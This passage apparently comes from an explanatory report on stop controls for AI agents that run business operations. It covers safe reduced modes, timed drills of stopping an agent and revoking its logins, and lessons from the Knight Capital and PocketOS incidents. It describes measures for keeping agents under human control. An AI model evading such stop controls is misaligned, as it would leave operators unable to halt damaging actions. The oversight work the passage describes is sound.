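The balance would be different for an agent that assigns hospital beds or controls the heating in a care home, because a sudden stop could hurt someone within hours. A company that runs such an agent needs to decide in advance on a safe reduced mode, in which the agent might only make suggestions or hold its last safe setting. The retailer can do something similar by blocking payments while the agent continues to collect photographs and order numbers, which shortens the queue for whoever takes over.

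### Drills and data

The internal auditors who plant faults to test the retailer's alerts can also test its stop control by planting a run of overpayments at two in the morning. They should record when the first bad payment left, when the alert sounded, when somebody decided to act and when the last bad payment left. They should then check whether any of the agent's logins still work. If 20 such drills all end within 45 minutes, the retailer can be about 95% confident that at least 86% of real stops would too, provided the drills resemble real faults.

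Some drills should run under heavy load, since Knight's monitoring screen lagged when staff most needed it. EU trading firms must test their systems every year at twice the highest volume of the previous six months. In other drills, staff should restore deleted records from a backup and time the recovery. PocketOS would have learned from such a drill, before an emergency, that its backups were on the same storage volume as its data.

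Drills carry their own risks. Knight ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend in October 2011, and on the Monday one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data to generate prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without asking which other systems could send bad orders, and ten months later the router sent bad orders too.

Researchers would need to know the same four times, and the loss at each, for many real incidents to settle how much companies should rely on a stop control. If most of the loss came between the alert and the stop, as in the retailer's slow case, giving more people the authority to act would prevent much of it. If most of it came before any alert, as at PocketOS, companies would do better to spend the money on limits, delayed deletion and separate backups.
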